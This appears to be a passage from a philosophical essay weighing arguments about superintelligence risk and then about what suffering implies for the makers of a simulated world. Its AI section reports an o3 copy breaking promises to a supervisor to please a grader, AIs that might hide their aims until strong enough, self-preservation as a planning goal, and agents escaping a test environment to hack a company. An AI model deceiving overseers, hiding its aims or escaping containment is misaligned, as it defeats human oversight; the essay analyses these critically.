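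I don't think the list favors either theory much. A model that has learned from human writing will probably misbehave in recognizably human ways, whatever its goals are. The examples are better evidence against the claim that training reliably produces what developers want. As S.K. points out, human drives wouldn't guarantee our safety, since humans have committed genocide.

Nobody can test the prediction about superintelligence in advance, so it is fair to call it unfalsifiable. That charge is less fair to the theory of training behind the prediction, which experiments can test. If later copies of o3 had kept doing what their developers wanted even when they believed the grader wanted something else, that would have been evidence against the view that training gives models unintended aims. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their case much stronger by saying which results of such experiments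 would change their minds.

Barnett and colleagues make a prediction about untested systems too. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems. They point out that language models have become much easier to control since GPT-1. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can fix an AI's values only while it is too weak to stop them, and that the fix must then work the first time in an AI strong enough to kill everyone.

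Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a sharp line. They say AIs will pass through a stage like Microsoft's, too powerful to switch off like a tool but unable to take over the world. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario in which a company improves its models step by step and misses the change in their aims. The scenario describes one way gradual development could fail, but it isn't evidence that it would. Gradual progress would help if partly capable AIs revealed their aims by acting too early, but it would help much less if they could judge when to wait.

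### Whether AI wants anything

Some critics think the argument goes wrong earlier, by assuming a superintelligence would want anything at all. In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a warning about "Evolvable AI" by three biologists and AI scholars, a commentary by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, and a reply from the three. Boudry continues the exchange in *What Does AI Want?* (2026).

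Boudry, whose work with Leuridan defended the testing of design arguments, distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have goals in the sense of lasting drives that they carry from one situation to the next, including a strong urge to survive. Digital systems, he argues, have goals only in the sense of narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on the context and involve no sense of self. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects a superintelligent AI to just sit there waiting for our input.

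The three authors had written that deception already emerges from training and that AIs might soon use it to gain leverage over people. Boudry thinks AIs only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to love. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. Once developers have released a language model, fooling people has no effect on its future copies.

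This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have an animal's fear of death or hunger for status. But an agent doesn't need a stake in its own survival to mislead people. The late copy of o3 usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job. Refusing to call this deception doesn't help the supervisor who relied on the promise.

Boudry's argument also doesn't answer Bostrom's, which derives self-preservation from planning. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. Boudry could reply that current systems have no long-term goals, but that may change. One of his readers pointed out that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle has been doubling about every seven months. Another cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment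 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an AI can cause serious trouble while pursuing an assigned task, but not that the AI had a lasting aim of its own.

Boudry accepts that AIs could develop drives like an animal's if they copied themselves in the wild and natural selection acted on the copies for long enough. For that reason, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs.

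### Humanlike and machinelike pictures

When people have little evidence of what an AI wants, they tend to imagine it wants something familiar. Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazines whose covers showed giant insects carrying off women. The artists found women attractive and evidently didn't consider whether giant insects would too.

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against treating AI as a person or as a "mere machine". Kasparov made the second mistake in 1989, when he said no machine would ever beat him because machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996, Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way he thought only a human would, and in 1997 it beat him in a match. It found such moves by searching enormous numbers of positions, without any passion for chess.

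Kasparov's mistake was about ability, but both pictures also introduce values that nobody has argued for:

| Claim | Picture | Value it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AIs will turn on us because we made them work without pay | Humanlike | A sense of fairness and a wish for revenge |
| AIs will look after us because we created them | Humanlike | Gratitude |
| An AI will carry out its instructions until they destroy us by accident | Machinelike | Obedience to the wording of a command |
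| A superintelligence will sit and wait for our next request | Machinelike | No aims beyond answering |

The supplement objects to the third claim even though that claim ends in the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. They worry that a superintelligence would understand perfectly well what people meant by their instructions but wouldn't care.

To find the unstated value that a forecast about a superintelligence depends on, a reader can imagine the AI with different values and see whether the forecast changes. For example, the forecast that an unpaid AI would resent its work depends on the AI having a sense of fairness, since without one it would have no reason for resentment. The reader can then ask what in the AI's design or training would have produced that value.

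The same test applies to more careful writers. Boudry describes the goals of digital systems as "programmed", which suggests that an AI has only the aims its makers gave it. But developers don't program a language model's aims line by line, and what it does sometimes surprises them. Christiano's examples of what societies would pay for come from human beings, so they support his forecast only if training gives an AI some of the same concern.

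The claim that a superintelligence would be indifferent also needs support, even if nobody set out to make it kind. Language models learn from text that is full of kindness, along with cruelty and everything else people write about. A forecaster who expects indifference has to explain why none of that kindness would become part of what the superintelligence wants.

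## Applying the steps to the makers of a simulated world

If our world is a computer simulation, the suffering in it is evidence of what its makers value. They would have much of a god's power over us. But they might not be good, and there might be many of them, each running different worlds.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from the computing power that an advanced civilization could have. He estimates that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind, using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. He assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. The share of people like us who live in simulations is then:

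share = s × i × N ÷ (s × i × N + 1)

Here s is the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach the advanced stage, i is the fraction of those that are interested in simulating people like us, and N is the average number of simulations each interested civilization runs. If s and i are both 0.1 and N is 1,000, the share is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 percent. N could be far larger, so the share is close to 100 percent unless s or i is close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations reach the advanced stage, almost no advanced civilizations run such simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

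The argument doesn't settle which claim is true. Harris writes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at about 20 percent, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has put it at about 25 percent. Schwitzgebel (2024) puts it between 0.1 and 1 percent in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*.

### What is observed and what is supposed

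We observe suffering but only suppose that there are simulators. The suffering could help answer two questions: whether we live in a simulation and, if we do, what its makers are like. It might be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on the other.

How much suffering there is to explain depends partly on the kind of simulation. Bostrom mentions the far-fetched idea that simulators gave us false memories of suffering, which nobody could take seriously while in pain. Philosophy Bear, a blogger responding to Chalmers's book *Reality+*, points out that simulated people couldn't be sure their world's past happened as it seems to have. But Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues that the obvious way to produce detailed memories of people and places is to simulate those people and places. In any case, there is plenty of suffering in the present. Cancer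 alone kills around 80,000 children a year, according to an estimate cited by Dainton in *Natural evil*.

### The competing inferences

Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that suffering makes it less likely that we live in a simulation. Simulators would know about our suffering and could prevent it, so they would allow it only if they didn't care enough. Facal thinks they probably would care, because simulating a universe takes a cooperative civilization, cooperation requires altruism, and cooperative species tend to extend their concern to more and more beings. He cites as evidence human history, in which deaths from war and murder have become rarer, and countries have abolished slavery and torture and given women the vote. He doesn't estimate how much the suffering lowers the probability.

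Dainton starts from belief in God and uses simulators to explain natural evils, such as earthquakes and diseases, which no human choice seems to cause. If simulators chose the settings of our world, they are to blame for its earthquakes, just as the designers of a violent video game are responsible for its violence. God would have made only the world the simulators live in, which may contain far less natural evil. Dainton's solution would also work if our brains were connected to a machine that controls our experiences, or if we lived in an artificial physical world, like the hero of *The Truman Show*, so it doesn't depend on computers being conscious.

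Dainton adds that natural evil gives a firm believer in God a strong reason to think we live in a simulation. Suppose a believer initially gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of 0.01, and thinks that natural evils like ours would occur with probability 0.5 in a simulated world but only 0.001 in one that God made directly. The probability of a simulation then rises to 0.83. Someone who isn't sure that God exists can't argue this way, because a world that nobody made could easily contain such evils.

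The philosopher Dustin Crummett, whose work Facal discusses, groups this solution with older accounts that blame natural evils on the wrongdoing of God's creatures, either demons or the humans who turned away from God in the Fall. Dainton objects that science explains earthquakes and diseases without demons. A defender can answer that demons corrupted the laws of nature long ago and don't cause each earthquake. But a struggle between God's allies and demons should have left some trace in those laws, as Hume said of warring gods. The Fall can't easily explain why animals suffered long before people existed. Simulators could have chosen uniform laws and a long history, and Bostrom's argument gives some reason, independent of evil, to believe that simulators exist.

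Schwitzgebel argues that the makers either couldn't prevent the bad things that happen or preferred not to. He thinks anyone able to build a world could probably improve it, for instance by giving Hitler a heart attack, which nobody would have thought miraculous. He concludes that our creators, if we have any, are "cruel or at best grossly irresponsible".

In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) argue that our universe is probably a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", a common name for a superintelligence whose goal has nothing to do with human welfare. As it spread through space, it would want to know what other superintelligences it might meet and what share of its resources to put into defense. It could find out by simulating many biological species that are about to build a superintelligence. It would let our suffering continue because it was indifferent to it.

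### Counting worlds instead of civilizations

Facal asks what most advanced civilizations would be like. But if we live in a simulation, how likely our makers are to care about us also depends on how many worlds each kind of civilization runs. Miller and Turchin point out that we are more likely to be in a simulation run by "whoever creates many simulations". This is a selection effect, because a civilization that runs more worlds has more chances to have made ours.

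In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, Gualeni (2021) suggests why a caring civilization might run only one world like ours. Our world might be the first simulation in which beings who matter morally appeared. Once the makers saw the suffering, they wouldn't run another, but they might refuse to turn the first one off because that would kill everyone in it. A civilization that didn't care would have no such reason to stop at one.

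Suppose that 90 of every 100 civilizations care and run one such world each, while the other 10 don't care and run 1,000 each.

| Makers | Civilizations | Worlds run by each | Total worlds | Share of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 90 | 1 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Uncaring | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.1% |

Nine in ten civilizations care, but about 99 percent of the worlds have uncaring makers.

This also weakens Facal's argument against the simulation hypothesis. Suppose the same numbers apply to all simulated worlds, happy or not, and an observer starts with a 0.2 probability that we live in one. Suffering like ours has a probability of 0.5 if nobody made our world or if its makers don't care, and 0.05 if they do.

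| How the observer estimates whether our makers would care | Probability that they would | Probability of a simulation, given the suffering |
|---|---|---|
| By counting civilizations | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| By counting worlds | 0.009 | 0.199 |

Suffering is strong evidence against a simulation if we count civilizations, but almost no evidence if we count simulated worlds, because nearly all of those worlds would then be as likely to contain suffering as a world that nobody made. If uncaring civilizations run 1,000 worlds each and caring ones run one each, uncaring civilizations run half of all simulated worlds even if they are only one in every 1,001 civilizations.

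Facal considers the possibility that one malevolent person made our world and replies that no one person could gather the resources to simulate a universe. But Bostrom thinks simulators would need to simulate only people's brains and whatever those people observe, which would take far less computing power. He also points out that moral disapproval wouldn't prevent such simulations unless civilizations could enforce a ban on them.

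The 99 percent figure depends on caring civilizations running few worlds. Philosophy Bear imagines makers who value both happiness and variety. After creating every sufficiently different blissful life, they go on to create lives that are partly good and partly bad. If caring civilizations ran 1,000 worlds each and uncaring ones ran one each, more than 99.9 percent of worlds would have caring makers.

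The number of people in each world matters too. Schwitzgebel describes a society that runs a million simulations of one person and a single simulation of a planet with a billion people. A simulated person in that society is 1,000 times as likely to be on the planet as in one of the small simulations. Likewise, if each world with uncaring makers had only a thousandth as many people as each world with caring ones, 90 percent of simulated people would have caring makers.

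### Which objectives fit the suffering

A world like ours might come from makers who wanted suffering, or from makers who wanted something else and accepted the suffering that came with it. Chalmers thinks future simulators would have the same kinds of reasons as today's, including science, engineering and prediction. For example, they might simulate universes with different laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. They might also decide against running a simulation because they considered it unethical, too expensive or uninteresting.

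A maker whose main aim was cruelty could have made a much worse world. Dainton describes the machine-run hells in Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, where billions of conscious beings suffer almost without relief. Our world contains too much pleasure to fit that aim well. Schwitzgebel's suggestion that our makers are cruel is therefore weaker than his suggestion that they are irresponsible. Irresponsibility fits both a scientist who treats us as lab animals and a careless teenager playing a game.

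Miller and Turchin's hypothesis explains why a maker would tolerate suffering, but it reveals little about the maker's final goal. The simulation's supposed purpose is to learn about rivals, which would help with almost any goal, including a kind one. One reader of *Our Reality* points out that a superintelligence that shared its creators' values would also want this information. Miller and Turchin argue that our history probably isn't entertainment because it lacks a satisfying plot, but a biological civilization could still have simulated it for scientific research.

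They also think it suspicious that we live just as people are about to build superintelligence. They repeat this point in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to the supposed AI. But historians descended from us might find this period just as interesting as the AI would.

Dainton's argument passes this check because it works with any flawed simulators, whatever they wanted. The main alternative to his account is that nobody made our world, which he rules out by assuming that God exists.

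### Mistakes and side effects

Perhaps the makers cared but something went wrong. Gualeni suggests that they never expected beings like us to emerge, or that they forgot about the simulation and left it running. Facal mentions that a thousand of our years might last a second in the makers' world, too little time for them to step in. He replies that each such detail makes the story less probable. It does, but the possibilities add up. If together they raised the likelihood of our suffering under caring makers from 0.05 to 0.1, the probability of a simulation, still counting by civilizations, would fall to 0.065 instead of 0.045, so Facal's argument still holds with a moderate allowance for mistakes.

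In the dam example, the best way to tell whether the builder wanted the flood was to see what happened when the water stopped short of the village. People have since found ways to reduce suffering, such as inventing anesthesia and eradicating smallpox, and nobody seems to have intervened to bring the suffering back. This is some evidence that any makers did not want suffering for its own sake, but it doesn't help us tell whether they accepted it or didn't know about it.

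Evidence about what the makers could have done also helps in inferring their values. Dainton notes that elephants, which rarely get cancer, have 20 copies of a tumor-suppressing gene, while humans have one. Makers who designed the human body in detail could therefore have looked for better protection against cancer without changing the laws of biology. But makers who chose only the laws and the starting conditions may never have decided anything about human genes.

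Facal expects caring makers to install an automatic stop that would end the simulation if suffering became unbearable, but he admits that we may not have reached the threshold. Gualeni adds that the makers may regard ending it as genocide. But if they had complete control, they could learn what they wanted to know and then go back and remove the suffering, so that nobody would ever have experienced it. Gualeni concludes that caring makers with complete control would leave us with a life like this only if they had forgotten us.

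The suffering is therefore fairly strong evidence against makers who cared about us and closely watched and controlled our world, but much weaker evidence against caring makers who had little control. Schwitzgebel would still call these makers irresponsible for starting a world full of conscious people without a good way to manage it.

### Independent grounds for the makers' aims

Facal's claim that simulators would care doesn't depend on our suffering or on any prior belief in simulators, so it passes Sober's test for assumptions about a designer. But the evidence for it comes from one species and is mixed. Gualeni observes that people justify intensive farming and animal experiments by the benefits to humans. Simulators might justify our suffering the same way.

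Facal's argument also doesn't cover the maker Miller and Turchin have in mind, a superintelligence that has taken over from its creators. He assumes that only a cooperative civilization could run a simulation like ours. But such a superintelligence could use the technology its creators had produced by cooperating, and wouldn't need partners of its own.

Miller and Turchin have good reason to think that such an AI would want to learn about its rivals, but much weaker reason to think it would do so by creating conscious people. They acknowledge that it might estimate what other superintelligences were like without running simulations, or run efficient simulations that contained nobody conscious. One reader compares these efficient simulations to those of engineers, who simulate cars without simulating every molecule.

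Their hypothesis also fits opposite observations a little too easily. They say the complexity of our world supports it, because an accurate simulation would have to be complex. They also say the simplicity of the laws of physics supports it, because simple laws take less computation, though they admit this conflicts with the previous point. Somebody who can choose the maker's priorities after seeing the world can explain either feature, just as any row of coins can be explained by supposing that the arranger wanted it.

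Gualeni assumes that an advanced civilization would be morally advanced, and sets aside evil makers as philosophically uninteresting. He can therefore ask what would excuse good makers, but the excuses he finds aren't evidence that our makers are good. His conclusion that our suffering is probably not futile depends on the makers not being evil or deranged.

Bostrom's argument gives some support to the idea that Dainton's simulators exist, but there is much less support for Dainton's picture of the world they live in. To let believers keep their trust in scripture, he suggests that the main events of the Bible also took place in the simulators' world or in the world at the bottom of a chain of simulations. That world would need a history like ours but with far less disease and disaster, and Dainton leaves open how that could happen. The main reason to believe in such a world is that it would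 reconcile the believer's other beliefs.

### Reasons the makers might have

The makers may also have reasons for our suffering that we can't see. Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator who explains that she has a limited computing budget, which she would lose if she spent it on paradise. She has made sure that every life is worth living overall, perhaps by adding an afterlife, and asks whether we would rather not have existed. Another possibility is that the makers are trying to bring back everyone who has ever died, and can recreate a person's character only by simulating the life that formed it. We might have agreed to this before we entered the simulation.

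Simulators are easier to excuse than an all-powerful God, who would have unlimited resources. But some of these excuses imply that the simulators don't care much about us. Facal considers the example of makers who let us suffer so that they could learn how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Such makers would value their own welfare and be willing to use us for it. Facal replies that they could have used simulated beings that don't feel anything. Bostrom, however, thinks it isn't obvious that something could behave exactly like a person without being conscious.

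Under Wykstra's condition, Schwitzgebel can't infer much from the absence of an obvious excuse, because we know nothing about the makers' world and could easily miss their reasons. But our ignorance isn't evidence that the makers are kind, since a hidden reason could just as well be selfish. The argument from the number of worlds that each civilization runs is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't depend on our failure to find an excuse, though it does depend on how many worlds makers with good reasons would run.

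A defender of the simulation hypothesis could answer Facal that we can't know what such advanced beings would do. But then we also can't know whether they would want to simulate people like us, which is what i represents in Bostrom's formula. We could still accept his claim that at least one of the three possibilities is true, because it allows for ignorance about i, but we couldn't be confident that we live in a simulation.

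Hidden reasons are a problem for Dainton too. He sees it as an advantage that his solution doesn't require God to be inscrutable, but God would still have allowed the simulators to make a world in which children die of cancer. Dainton replies that the laws of our own world already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, so simulations may not introduce a new kind of horror. A believer would still need to explain why God permits such technologies and why God didn't stop the simulators.
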